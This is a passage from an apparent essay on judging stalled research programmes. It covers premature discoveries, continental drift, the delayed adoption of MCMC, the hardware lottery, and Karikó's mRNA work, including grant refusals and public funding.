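The year 2000 is the hardest to judge. Neural networks had a commercial use, so their position was stronger than their reputation suggested. But support vector machines were about as accurate and easier to use, and nothing on the sheet indicated how large the later success of neural networks would be. A funder using the sheet would have chosen a modest, steady programme alongside larger support for the rivals. The formula from earlier, p > C/V, gives a similar answer. If CIFAR's programme cost about $10 million and success would have been worth $1 billion to users of speech and image recognition, a chance of success above 1%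 was enough to justify the funding. Banks were already using neural networks to read cheques, so 1% was not too high an estimate.

By 2010 the test would have supported more funding, mainly for computers and labelled data. A group in Lugano had just set the record on MNIST with an ordinary network trained on graphics processors, which suggested that making networks larger was itself improving results. A backer who waited for the ImageNet result two years later would have been competing with the largest technology companies.

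These verdicts were made with hindsight, and the choice of entries may favour the programme. A sceptic filling in the sheet for 2000 could fairly have added entries for abandoned neural-network products and grants that produced nothing useful. The advice for that year would then have been closer to evenly balanced, though the low cost of a small programme would still have counted in its favour.

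## Asking whether a missing technology holds a programme back

Neural networks took a long time to succeed partly because computers were slow and labelled photographs were scarce. Supporters of other stalled programmes often say that their idea is also sound but came too early. A backer who hears this needs to know exactly what is missing and whether the programme would succeed with it.

### What "ahead of its time" means

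In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* that a discovery is premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. This definition doesn't depend on hindsight, whereas people often call a discovery premature only because others ignored it and later changed their minds.

His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 discovery that genes are made of DNA. Avery's team extracted DNA from bacteria that cause pneumonia and added it to a mutant strain that had lost its protective capsule and become fairly harmless. Some of the mutants regained the ability to make the capsule. Geneticists discussed the result widely but could not build on it. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of the 20 essayists gave it more than a passing mention.

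Most biologists then thought that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order and so, like starch, could not carry information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA enters the cell and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Within months, geneticists accepted that genes are made of DNA.

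Avery had his result but lacked a link in theory. Other programmes cannot get their result because they lack a technology, as with messenger RNA medicines before there were fatty particles to carry the molecule into cells. The two problems can overlap, since Chargaff used a new technology, paper chromatography, to supply Avery's missing link. But the difference affects what to fund. Research on the composition of DNA persuaded people, while more of Avery's own experiments would probably have persuaded few.

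Prematurity is not a sign that a claim is true. Stent also applied the term to the theory behind experiments in which psychologists trained animals, gave extracts of their tissue to untrained animals by injection or in food, and reported that the memory had transferred. He called the theory premature "whether true or false", and noted that the experiments were hard to repeat. According to *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later book about his paper, he thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims.

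This is reasonable advice for most scientists, but risky if everyone follows it. Between 1914 and 1916, the chemist Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solids. Leading authorities thought it ridiculous because it conflicted with new ideas about electrical forces. In the 1930s physicists developed a theory of molecular forces that removed the conflict, but chemists had dismissed Polanyi's work so thoroughly that they rediscovered it only in the 1950s. A funder could have shortened the delay after the 1930s cheaply by paying someone to look again at rejected ideas once the accepted theory had changed.

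### Continental drift without a force

The theory of continental drift lacked both a theoretical link and an instrument. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since moved apart. He cited matching coastlines and fossils. In *Continental Drift*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes writes that mapmakers had noticed the matching coastlines in the seventeenth century and palaeontologists had noticed the matching fossils in the nineteenth. Some rock formations on distant continents were also surprisingly similar.

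The usual explanation for the fossils was that animals and plants had crossed land bridges, which later sank. But geologists were coming to accept that continents are made of light rock floating on denser rock, so a land bridge, like a continent, should not sink. Wegener's theory avoided this problem, but he had no convincing account of what moved the continents. The forces he suggested, from the Earth's rotation and the pull of the sun and moon, were weak.

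Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, calculated that these forces were far too small to push continents through the solid rock of the ocean floor. He was right, but his calculation did not rule out other forces. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust might carry the continents, which is much closer to the modern view. In *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change*, Corneliussen quotes Oreskes's verdict that Jeffreys's position had a strong mathematical basis but "remained unchanged, even as evidence to the contrary mounted".

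Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, disputes the common textbook explanation that geologists rejected the theory because of the missing force. She argues that geologists in the 1920s badly needed a new theory. Many had believed that mountains formed as the Earth cooled and shrank, but the discovery that radioactive rocks give off heat undermined this idea. In 1921 the geologist Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building".

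Reactions also varied by country, though Jeffreys's calculation applied everywhere. *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (Oreskes, 1999) describes how American earth scientists united against drift and even called it unscientific, while their European colleagues were more receptive. Among the American objectors, Harry Fielding Reid thought that geologists should work backwards from observations to causes, rather than guess at a cause and deduce its effects. Charles Schuchert believed that drift broke the rule of explaining the Earth's past by processes still at work today. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* also points out that few North American geologists studied the Southern Hemisphere, where drift would have answered more of their questions.

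*American Intransigence* (2007) disputes historians' frequent claim that a 1926 symposium of petroleum geologists in New York turned Americans against Wegener, because Americans had already discussed drift extensively. It also finds the papers against him too weak to justify rejecting every version of the theory. The missing force was probably one of several reasons for the rejection, and a backer in 1930 who treated it as decisive would have given Jeffreys's result too much weight.

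### Stripes on the sea floor

The decisive evidence came from magnetometers, instruments that measure magnetic fields. Navies had used them in the Second World War to find submarines, and researchers later towed them behind ships to map the ocean floor. By 1961, surveys off the west coast of North America had revealed long parallel stripes where the magnetic field was alternately slightly stronger and slightly weaker than expected, a pattern nobody could explain.

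Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge University published an explanation in 1963. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had reached it independently, but two journals rejected his paper. The explanation combined two ideas that were still controversial. One was that new rock rises at mid-ocean ridges and moves away on both sides. The other was that the Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times. Molten rock records the direction of the field as it cools, so a moving sea floor would preserve the reversals as stripes.

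The hypothesis predicted that the stripes on one side of a ridge would mirror those on the other, and that their widths would match the times between reversals, which other researchers were working out from lava on land. In 1963 both the surveys and the reversal dates were too poor to test this convincingly.

The test came in 1966, when Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler of Columbia University published magnetic profiles from a research ship that had crossed a ridge in the South Pacific. One profile was almost perfectly symmetrical about the ridge, and its pattern fitted the dates from land. Most earth scientists accepted moving continents within a few years.

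The stripes also give the speed. The most recent reversal happened about 780,000 years ago. Suppose that the matching edge of a stripe lies 35 km from the centre of the ridge (a round figure for illustration). The sea floor on that side has moved at

3,500,000 cm ÷ 780,000 years ≈ 4.5 cm a year,

and if the other side moves equally fast, the two are separating at about 9 cm a year. An earlier reversal, about 2.58 million years ago, then provides a check. At the same speed its edge should lie about 116 km from the ridge. If it is somewhere else, either the speed has changed or the explanation is wrong.

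Supporters of continental drift did not build this instrument, and in 1930 nobody could reasonably have told a backer to wait for magnetic surveys of the sea floor. As with Prout's hypothesis, the work that vindicated the idea came largely from outside the programme.

### The tool that statisticians overlooked

Bayesian statistics had the opposite problem, because the tool it needed already existed. A Bayesian statistician gives each possible value of an unknown quantity a probability and revises the probabilities in the light of data. For an unknown θ and data y, the rule is

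p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) ÷ p(y).

Realistic problems are difficult because they have many unknowns, and finding the probability of any one requires summing over all possible values of the others. Trying 20 values for each of six unknowns means 20⁶, or 64 million, combinations, and twenty unknowns would mean about 10²⁶. Statisticians had much better methods than trying every combination, but in 1985 a leading group was still reporting success only on problems with up to six unknowns.

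Nicholas Metropolis and his colleagues at Los Alamos had published a way round this in 1953, to calculate the properties of large collections of particles. It belongs to a family of methods now called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). In a statistical problem it works like this:

1. Start with any value of θ and propose a small random change.
2. Calculate p(y | θ) × p(θ) for the new value and the old one, and divide the first by the second to get a ratio r. The troublesome p(y) is the same for both, so it cancels.
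3. If r is 1 or more, move to the new value. Otherwise move with probability r, and if the move fails, count the old value again.
4. Repeat many times. The share of steps spent at each value approaches that value's probability.

Suppose there are two values, A and B, and A is twice as probable as B. A proposal to move from B to A always succeeds, and one from A to B succeeds half the time. In the long run the moves in each direction must balance, so B's share of the time is half of A's, and the method spends two-thirds of its time at A.

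*A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Robert and Casella, 2008) traces what happened next. W. K. Hastings adapted the method for statisticians in 1970, but few used it. In 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman restored degraded images with a version called the Gibbs sampler, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Mainstream statisticians took up MCMC only after Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith published a paper in 1990. A conference in February 1991 had three full days of talks on simulation methods of this kind.

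In a 1989 report version of *Sampling Based Approaches to Calculating Marginal Densities*, Gelfand and Smith wrote that the Gibbs sampler's potential for ordinary statistical problems "seems to have been overlooked". Sampling was attractive because people without expertise in the existing methods could use it. Gelfand and Smith did not claim that it was more efficient than those methods in expert hands.

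Robert and Casella attribute the gap of more than thirty years partly to a lack of computing power. That explanation is convincing for the early period. The Los Alamos team's runs of 48 to 64 iterations, plus 16 to warm up, took four to five hours. At that speed, 10,000 iterations would have taken about a month, although many statistical problems have far fewer unknowns than theirs.

A lack of computing power explains the 1980s less well. In *From EM to Data Augmentation*, Tanner and Wong (2010) point out that by 1987 researchers at American universities could leave departmental computers running overnight for free. Leading Bayesians still recommended other methods, and one published a paper that year called "Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound". In 1988 Smith himself wrote that better hardware and methods seemed to have removed the "excuses" for the lack of general Bayesian software, but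 he did not have MCMC in mind.

Tanner and Wong think the main obstacle was that statisticians' problems looked different from physicists'. Physicists studied huge numbers of identical particles, while a statistician might have a few unknowns of different kinds. To make the method practical, statisticians often had to add artificial unknowns that made each step easy to calculate. Tanner and Wong had introduced this technique to mainstream statistics in 1987, so their history gives their own work an important part. But what Bayesians recommended in print at the time supports their account. Cheap computers probably explain why MCMC spread so fast after 1990, and unfamiliarity explains much of the delay just before.

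Bayesian statistics was not badly neglected by then. An international meeting on the subject in 1987 had 31 invited papers and 33 others. The new tool also did not change every field equally. Poirier (2006), in *The growth of Bayesian methods in statistics and economics since 1970*, counted journal articles containing "Bayes" or "Bayesian". He found growth in statistics, but the growth in economics was mostly in theory rather than in econometrics, the branch that analyses data. A backer in the 1970s could have done more good by having a few statisticians work alongside physicists than by buying them a computer.

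### Do tools decide which ideas win?

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that research ideas have often succeeded because they suited the available hardware and software, whether or not they were better than their rivals. She thinks the problem is getting worse because specialised chips make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path". *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI. Chips optimised for transformers, the dominant kind of language model, could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might prove better in the long run.

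The hardware lottery is real in the sense that graphics processors favoured neural networks over methods that could not use them. It is much harder to show that a particular losing idea would have succeeded on suitable hardware, because usually nobody has run it on machines designed for it.

Alexander Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, examined all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in science between 1901 and 2022. By his count, 149 of them, or 28%, were methods or instruments. He also identified ten tools, including the electron microscope, X-ray diffraction and the laser, that each contributed to at least four later prize-winning discoveries. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 scientific fields to new methods.

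Other evidence suggests that tools now take up a larger share of research. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) used a machine-learning classifier to sort more than 3 million articles. The share that mainly contributed a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019, with the sharpest increase around 1990. The classifier was more than 93% accurate, but it did not count the discoveries that followed from those methods.

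These studies make it plausible that a lack of tools holds back a lot of science. They don't show how often a stalled programme succeeds once its tool arrives, because a sample of Nobel Prizes contains only successes. Krauss's larger 2024 sample has the same limitation, because the 228 discoveries it added came from textbook lists of the greatest scientists (*Redefining the scientific method*). Estimating the success rate would require a list of programmes that were waiting for a tool, including those that got it and still failed.

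### Checking the excuse

Researchers in any failing programme can blame its lack of results on a tool that does not exist yet. The claim is convenient because, if neither a sound programme nor a hopeless one could produce anything without the tool, twenty years without results should not change a backer's estimate of the programme's chances.

Once the tool arrives, a lack of results should lower the estimate much faster than in the earlier example, where twenty years without a confirmed prediction lowered it from 50% to 23%. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a sound programme now has an 80% chance of a clear result within five years and a hopeless one has a 5% chance. Five years without a clear result would then lower the estimate from 50% to about 17%.

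Supporters can avoid this drop by saying that they need an even better tool. So it is worth asking them beforehand what the tool must do, and what they would conclude if it did that and the programme still made no progress.

It is a good sign if the missing tool is improving for reasons unrelated to the programme. Navies paid for better magnetometers to hunt submarines, and businesses paid for better computers. The programme then gets its tool without funding it, and a backer can estimate when it will be ready. If a method needs 1,000 times more computing power than a given budget buys today, and the power that budget buys doubles every two years, the wait is about ten doublings, or twenty years.

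If only the programme needs a tool, nobody else may build it, so the cost of backing the programme should include the cost of building the tool. That cost can be low. Krauss estimates that the first versions of the ten tools he discusses each cost less than $10,000 in 2025 prices, although his figures seem to cover equipment and not salaries. Most of the inventors set out to overcome the limits of an existing instrument. Supporters who have waited decades for a cheap tool without trying to build it should have to explain why.

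Supporters should also say in advance what the tool will show. Vine, Matthews and Morley's hypothesis implied a mirror-image pattern three years before a clear one appeared, and an asymmetrical pattern would have counted against it. By contrast, John Hammersley and David Handscomb wrote in their 1964 textbook that Monte Carlo methods would "one day reach an impressive maturity". They were right, but nobody could have used their prediction to decide when to stop waiting.

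The most useful check is whether a small version already works. The Gemans' image restoration was a working example of MCMC six years before most statisticians took it up, and NETtalk was a similar example for neural networks. A small success doesn't guarantee a large one, as Minsky and Papert warned, but it shows that the idea can produce some results without the missing technology.

Researchers can prepare while they wait for a missing technology. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on language research, recommends anticipating new hardware and developing algorithms for it before it is widely available. This requires a few salaries rather than a large laboratory, so it suits a programme that passes some of the checks but whose tool has no expected arrival date.

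Continental drift would have done badly on these checks in 1930. Its supporters had no particular instrument to wait for and couldn't demonstrate a moving continent on a small scale. But they could do useful work without a new instrument, such as comparing rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and a backer could have funded that on its own merits.

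## Weighing the refusals of grant reviewers: messenger RNA

Reviewers may reject a grant application because a needed technology is missing, the idea seems wrong, or the applicant seems unlikely to succeed. Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist working in the United States, probably met all three objections. In the 1990s she wanted to make medicines from messenger RNA (mRNA), but according to Rockefeller University's *Katalin Karikó*, reviewers rejected every grant application she wrote. In 2023 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman won the Nobel Prize in medicine for discoveries that the Nobel Assembly (2023) called critical to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19.

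Her case shows that reviewers can be wrong about an important idea. A backer needs to know how far a string of refusals should lower the estimated chance of success, which is harder to determine.

### Three obstacles

As a medicine, mRNA could supply the instructions for any protein that a patient lacks and then break down. Unlike DNA, it does not insert itself into chromosomes and cause mutations. It could also work as a vaccine, by getting the patient's cells to make a piece of a virus that the immune system then learns to recognise.

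Researchers could not make chosen mRNAs in a test tube until 1984. They then faced three problems. Enzymes in the body destroy unprotected mRNA, the oily membrane around each cell repels it, and the immune system reacts to it as a sign of infection.

The immune reaction comes from sensors called Toll-like receptors. Humans have ten known types, and *The Pivotal Role of Chemical Modifications in mRNA Therapeutics* explains that four of them respond to DNA or RNA. TLR3 detects double-stranded RNA, while TLR7 and TLR8 detect single-stranded RNA. When RNA triggers these receptors, the cell releases interferons and other inflammatory signals, which switch on enzymes that break RNA down. The reaction can therefore both harm the patient and destroy the medicine.

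By 1995, research on mRNA had produced some encouraging results. Researchers had put mRNA into fatty capsules in 1978, injected it into rodents that then made the encoded protein, and tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993. At the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), Karikó and the cardiologist Elliot Barnathan used a commercial fatty carrier to get mRNA into human cells in dishes. The cells made large amounts of a working protein that helps break down blood clots. But most researchers still thought mRNA was too unstable to become a medicine.

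### The experiment of 2005

Karikó met Weissman in 1997, when he had just joined Penn and wanted to make a vaccine against HIV. She made mRNA for an HIV protein, and they delivered it to dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to an infection. The cells produced plenty of the protein but also released strong inflammatory signals.

A clue came from comparing natural kinds of RNA. In *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors*, Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues (2005) added RNA from several sources to human dendritic cells and measured one inflammatory signal eight hours later. RNA from bacteria provoked a strong response. So did RNA from mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy and descend from bacteria. Mammalian transfer RNA, a small molecule that helps assemble proteins, provoked no detectable response.

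This pattern matched a chemical difference. RNA consists of four kinds of building block, called nucleosides, and cells modify some of them after making the strand. Up to a quarter of the nucleosides in mammalian transfer RNA are modified, but very few in mitochondrial RNA are.

Natural RNAs differ in many other respects, so the correlation could have been misleading. The team tested the explanation directly:

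1. They made RNA in test tubes, replacing one or two of the four ordinary nucleosides with modified versions. One replacement was pseudouridine, a rearranged form of the nucleoside uridine.
2. They confirmed that the modified and ordinary strands were intact and of the expected size.
3. They put the RNA into cells engineered to carry TLR3, TLR7 or TLR8. The original cells had a little TLR3 of their own, so the team suppressed it in the lines they used to study the other two sensors.
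4. They repeated the test on dendritic cells, which carry several sensors at once.
5. They varied the number of modified nucleosides in each strand.

Ordinary RNA activated all three sensors, TLR3, TLR7 and TLR8. Each of the five modifications tested blocked the response from TLR7 and TLR8, although one sometimes allowed a weak signal. Only two blocked the response from TLR3, and pseudouridine had little or no effect on it.

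In dendritic cells taken straight from blood, the effect depended on which nucleoside was modified. RNA with modified uridine no longer provoked the cells, but RNA with a modified form of either of two other nucleosides was almost as inflammatory as ordinary RNA. The team inferred that these cells probably had another sensor. The result also suggested that uridine was the nucleoside to replace.

It took surprisingly few changes to weaken the reaction. In laboratory-grown dendritic cells, modifying three to six of the 1,571 nucleosides in a strand measurably reduced the signal, and modifying 14 to 29 cut it by about half.

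According to a later review, *RNA-triggered innate immunity*, pseudouridine works because it hinders the enzymes that process RNA into a form the sensors can detect, and because it stops the RNA from binding to TLR7 and TLR8.

This convincingly addressed one of the three obstacles, but a reader in 2005 could easily have missed its medical importance. The paper's summary describes the result as a discovery about how the immune system recognises bacteria and damaged tissue, and does not mention medicines or vaccines. Penn Medicine (2005) likewise explained how modifications help the body tell its own RNA from foreign RNA.

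The medical case became stronger in 2008, when the team reported that cells made more protein from mRNA containing pseudouridine than from ordinary mRNA. Mice also made more protein from the modified mRNA and had a weaker immune response to it. By 2012 the team had learned to remove contaminants that caused some of the remaining inflammation. Mice injected with purified mRNA for the hormone erythropoietin produced more red blood cells.

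### The fatty particles

Modified mRNA still needed protection from enzymes and a way into cells. Lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty particles that enclose the mRNA, provided both. Pieter Cullis and his colleagues at the University of British Columbia pioneered them with substantial funding from the Canadian government.

Karikó had worked on this problem too. As an undergraduate in Hungary, she packed DNA into fatty capsules, and once spent about a week extracting more of the ingredients from brains that her supervisor got from a slaughterhouse. Decades later, she and Weissman tested candidate carriers from many laboratories. They used lipid nanoparticles to make a Zika vaccine that protected mice and monkeys.

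The COVID-19 vaccines also depended on research into the shape of viral proteins. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system a protein in the shape it has before the virus fuses with a cell. Researchers learned this in 2013 from a different respiratory virus and worked out the corresponding shape for a human coronavirus in 2016. The success of the vaccines therefore vindicated several lines of research, only some of them Karikó's.

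### How much the modification mattered

The COVID-19 vaccine from the German company CureVac is a partial test of Karikó and Weissman's contribution, because it used mRNA without modified nucleosides. *A third dose of the unmodified COVID-19 mRNA vaccine CVnCoV* reports that in a large trial it was 48.2% effective against illness of any severity and 70.7% effective against moderate to severe illness. According to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*, the modified vaccines from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech were almost twice as effective.

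Efficacy is the proportion of cases that a vaccine prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness with the vaccine ÷ rate of illness with a placebo).

If 100 people would have fallen ill without a vaccine, a vaccine with 48% efficacy leaves 52 cases and one with 90% efficacy leaves 10. The practical difference is therefore larger than "almost twice" suggests.

The vaccines differed in other ways, however, including dose. CureVac's contained 12 micrograms of mRNA, compared with 30 for Pfizer and BioNTech's and 100 for Moderna's. *Safety and immunogenicity of an mRNA-lipid nanoparticle vaccine candidate against SARS-CoV-2* describes CureVac's first trial, in which 213 volunteers received doses of 2 to 12 micrograms and 32 received a placebo. Antibody levels rose with the dose, so a larger dose might have protected people better. But side effects also became more frequent and severe, though most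 were mild or moderate.

CureVac tested low doses because researchers expected unmodified mRNA to cause a stronger immune reaction. If modification makes larger doses tolerable, part of the benefit of a larger dose is due to the modification.

The virus had also changed by the time of CureVac's large trial, which ran from December 2020 to April 2021. *Optimization of non-coding regions for a non-modified mRNA COVID-19 vaccine* notes that participants encountered multiple variants. The two modified vaccines had received emergency authorisation in the United States in December 2020. CureVac designed a second vaccine with the same viral protein, the same fatty particle and no modified nucleosides. It changed only the stretches of mRNA on either side of the protein's instructions. In earlier work, these changes had increased protein production and improved protection in mice. The large trial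 may therefore not have tested unmodified mRNA at its best.

A fair comparison would give the same dose of modified or unmodified mRNA to similar people in the same months. It seems likely that modification helped a great deal, but without such a comparison, nobody can calculate its effect from the difference between the trials. *Translatability scoring in prospective and retrospective COVID drug development cases* reports that CureVac's vaccine gave complete protection against hospitalisation and death in its trial, although the company never applied for permission to sell it.

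### Karikó's refusals

Even Barnathan, Karikó's first supporter at Penn, initially passed her over. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), he decided he had not found the right person for a job in his laboratory and planned to advertise it again. Karikó called his secretary and asked that he look at her application again. He hired her in 1989 as a research assistant professor, a post without tenure.

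Karikó submitted her first grant application, for mRNA-based gene therapy, in 1990. That application and the later ones failed, and in 1995 she lost her position. Ivanova (2023), in *The scientist whose research was key to developing the COVID vaccines*, writes that her superiors told her to give up her research or accept a demotion and a pay cut. That same week she was diagnosed with cancer, while a visa problem kept her husband in Hungary. She took the demotion and was then paid less than her laboratory technician.

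Other accounts explain the demotion differently. Rockefeller University says Karikó was demoted because she had not won promotion within the time allowed for her post. Good Science Project's *Reupping an Article on Katalin Kariko* blames her failure to get a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Both could be true, since a researcher without grants has trouble getting promoted. In Times Higher Education's *Karikó’s Nobel*, a Professor Eisen suspects that Penn penalised her for being a woman and an immigrant from Eastern Europe, but the article also notes that it is "hard to know" without the original documents.

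Individual colleagues kept Karikó in research. Barnathan paid her salary until he left Penn. David Langer, a doctor she had trained when he was a medical student, then persuaded the head of neurosurgery to employ her. Weissman began working with her soon afterwards.

The refusals continued after the experiment succeeded. *Nature* and *Science* rejected the 2005 paper, and *Nature* called it an "incremental contribution", according to Good Science Project. The journal *Immunity* published it, but no conference invitations followed. In 2009 Karikó asked Penn to reinstate her as a research assistant professor and was told, she says, that she was "not faculty quality". She left for BioNTech in 2013 and later said she had been "kicked out".

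Funders keep most reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot say exactly why the grant reviewers refused. Rockefeller University suggests that they doubted whether a basic scientist in a clinical department could succeed where large, experienced mRNA groups would not try. Bart Anderson, who worked with Karikó as a doctoral student, told Times Higher Education that the novelty of the subject was probably a major obstacle, but that she was also no salesman and lacked an influential network. Harvey Friedman, who ran Penn's infectious diseases division, recalled asking Weissman why the leading journals were not publishing the work and being told that "no one believed the data".

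Most of this testimony dates from after the vaccines made Karikó famous, and much of it comes from her or her admirers. The accounts are consistent on the main facts, but they don't establish how many applications she made or how good they were, and the applications could have been weak even if the idea was strong.

### The public money

Records of public spending depend less on memory. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) used the patents and published histories behind the vaccines to list 205 researchers. They traced those researchers' papers to 2,676 NIH grants and judged 34 of the grants directly related to one of four inventions: lipid nanoparticles, modified or synthetic mRNA, the shape of the viral protein, and mRNA vaccine technology. They then added spending by other federal agencies.

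By this count, the US government spent $337 million on directly related research and development between 1985 and 2019, in 2022 dollars:

| Source | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | $116 million | Basic research and clinical trials |
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the government's biodefence agency | $148 million | Moderna's Zika vaccine |
| Department of Defense | $72 million | Vaccine development at Moderna and CureVac |

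This funding was far more than the popular story of a lone, unfunded scientist suggests, but most of it came too late to help in 1995. The Department of Defense began investing in this kind of vaccine in 2011, and BARDA made its award in 2016. Together they provided about 65% of the total. Lalani and colleagues measured NIH support in grant-years, counting each year of funding for each grant. They found one directly related grant-year between 1985 and 2001, and 21 in 2019 alone.

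The $337 million could be too low or too high as a measure of support for mRNA. Lalani and colleagues call it a likely underestimate, because they excluded $5.9 billion in grants that were only indirectly related. Their method also started from people connected with the successful vaccines, so it would tend to miss grants to researchers whose mRNA work failed. But the total includes research on viral proteins that would have been useful for other kinds of vaccine.

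Comparing mRNA's funding with that of rival vaccine technologies is more informative. Lalani and colleagues cite a broader study which found that the NIH spent $17.2 billion on vaccine technologies before 2020, including $943 million, or about 5.5%, on mRNA vaccines. That share is small but not negligible, and it averages the poorly funded early years with the better-funded later ones.

Canada also supported lipid nanoparticles, and from the late 1990s Germany funded Özlem Türeci and Uğur Şahin, who later founded BioNTech. Private companies, including CureVac, were already working on mRNA by 2010, when Derrick Rossi of Harvard Medical School reported using modified mRNA to turn mature cells into stem cells. His result attracted the attention that Karikó and Weissman's papers had not, and helped launch Moderna.

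Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly. He concluded that BioNTech and Moderna were ready because of their long research and clinical experience with other diseases before the pandemic. Funding that began in 2020 could not have provided those years of experience.

The United States therefore did neglect mRNA medicine in the 1990s, but that neglect had largely ended by the early 2010s. Karikó's difficulties lasted longer than her field's, since she left Penn two years after the Department of Defense began investing in mRNA.

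### How far a refusal should lower the odds

Reviewers usually know more about a subject than a backer does, so a refusal is some evidence against an idea. Its strength depends on how much more often reviewers refuse bad ideas than good ones. Suppose a backer starts by giving an idea a 10% chance of working, and that reviewers refuse 90% of ideas that would fail and 60% of ideas that would work (all the figures in this example are invented). After one refusal the chance is

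(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 7%.

If the idea is so unusual that reviewers would refuse 85% of the workable ones too, the chance falls only to

(0.1 × 0.85) ÷ (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5%.

Reviewers may be worse at judging unusual work, because they judge partly by comparison with projects they have seen, and few of those resemble an unusual proposal. Fewer people are also qualified to assess it. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities told Times Higher Education that funding agencies are known to be reluctant to risk money on novel technologies, though this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

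The delay before results also matters, if Shaw is right that reviewers' scores predict nothing beyond five years. Karikó first applied in 1990, fifteen years before the 2005 experiment and thirty years before the vaccines. A reviewer at the time could have been right that she would have nothing useful to show within five years.

Repeated refusals are often not much more damning than one. If ten reviewers with the first set of refusal rates decided independently, their refusals would lower the chance from 10% to about 0.2%. But if all ten refused because they believed mRNA was too unstable, the last nine refusals would add very little evidence. The refusals Karikó received were probably closer to the second case. Penn's decision in 1995 was not independent of them either if it was based on her lack of grants.

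It helps to set the refusals beside what a backer could have known at the end of each year:

| Year | Evidence in favour | Main obstacles left | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Cultured cells and rodents had made protein from mRNA | Breakdown and delivery, plus an immune reaction that Karikó had yet to encounter | A small grant |
| 2005 | Modified mRNA no longer set off TLR7 or TLR8 in cells | Delivery, and proof that the method worked in animals | A grant for animal experiments |
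| 2008 | Modified mRNA produced more protein, with little immune reaction, in mice | A carrier safe enough for people | Much larger support, including for carriers |

The reviewers of the early 1990s were right that mRNA was unstable and hard to deliver, and Karikó did not yet have a solution. Those were defensible reasons to refuse her a large grant, but continuing the work would have cost so little that refusing every small grant was a poor bet. By 2009, the results in mice were much better evidence about the idea than the old refusals, however many there had been.

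The reasons for a refusal are more useful than the refusal itself. Applicants usually receive their reviews, so a backer can ask to read them. If reviewers found an error in the method, the backer should ask an expert to check it. If they named a real obstacle, the backer can ask whether the proposed work would help remove it. If they doubted the applicant's record or department, a collaborator might reduce the risk. If they did not believe the data, the backer can pay another laboratory to repeat the experiment, much as Skirrow's did for Marshall and Warren.

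People who have watched an applicant work can know things that reviewers don't. Barnathan, Langer and Weissman knew Karikó's work first hand and backed her with salaries, jobs or their own time. Such people may also be loyal friends, so their support is stronger evidence when they give something up to provide it.

Reviewers' dislike of an idea is not a reason to fund it. An article from the Good Science Project argues that it would be worth funding 10,000 people who resembled the younger Karikó even if only one of them achieved something as important as mRNA vaccines. At a hypothetical $1 million each, that would cost $10 billion. The estimated 20 million deaths that COVID-19 vaccines prevented in their first year make this bet look cheaper than it is, because the estimate covers every kind of COVID-19 vaccine and the mRNA vaccines needed at least three other inventions. German researchers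 were also working on mRNA, so some of the benefit might have arrived without her. One reader of the article replied that the most important ideas to fund look bad, but that most ideas that look bad are bad. The reader suggested having more independent funders and letting individuals act on their own judgement, which fits how Karikó survived as a researcher.

### Cancelled contracts, 2025 and 2026

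Government support for mRNA vaccines fell again after the vaccines had succeeded. In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026). On 5 August HHS announced that it was also winding down 22 BARDA projects worth nearly $500 million. It let a few contracts in their final stages continue and said the decision did not affect its other uses of mRNA.

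The cancelled awards totalled nearly four times the $337 million that Lalani and colleagues counted for the 35 years before the pandemic, without adjusting for inflation. Even so, the field was much stronger than in the 1990s, with large companies, products on the market and cancer trials.

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections". Rosen's *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reported that scientists called the government's claims about safety and effectiveness incorrect. Kennedy's statement is too broad, since even CureVac's relatively weak vaccine prevented about half of all cases and 71% of the moderate to severe ones. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) reported that the decision to end some contracts followed months of pressure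 from anti-vaccine activists, so politics explains it better than new evidence does.

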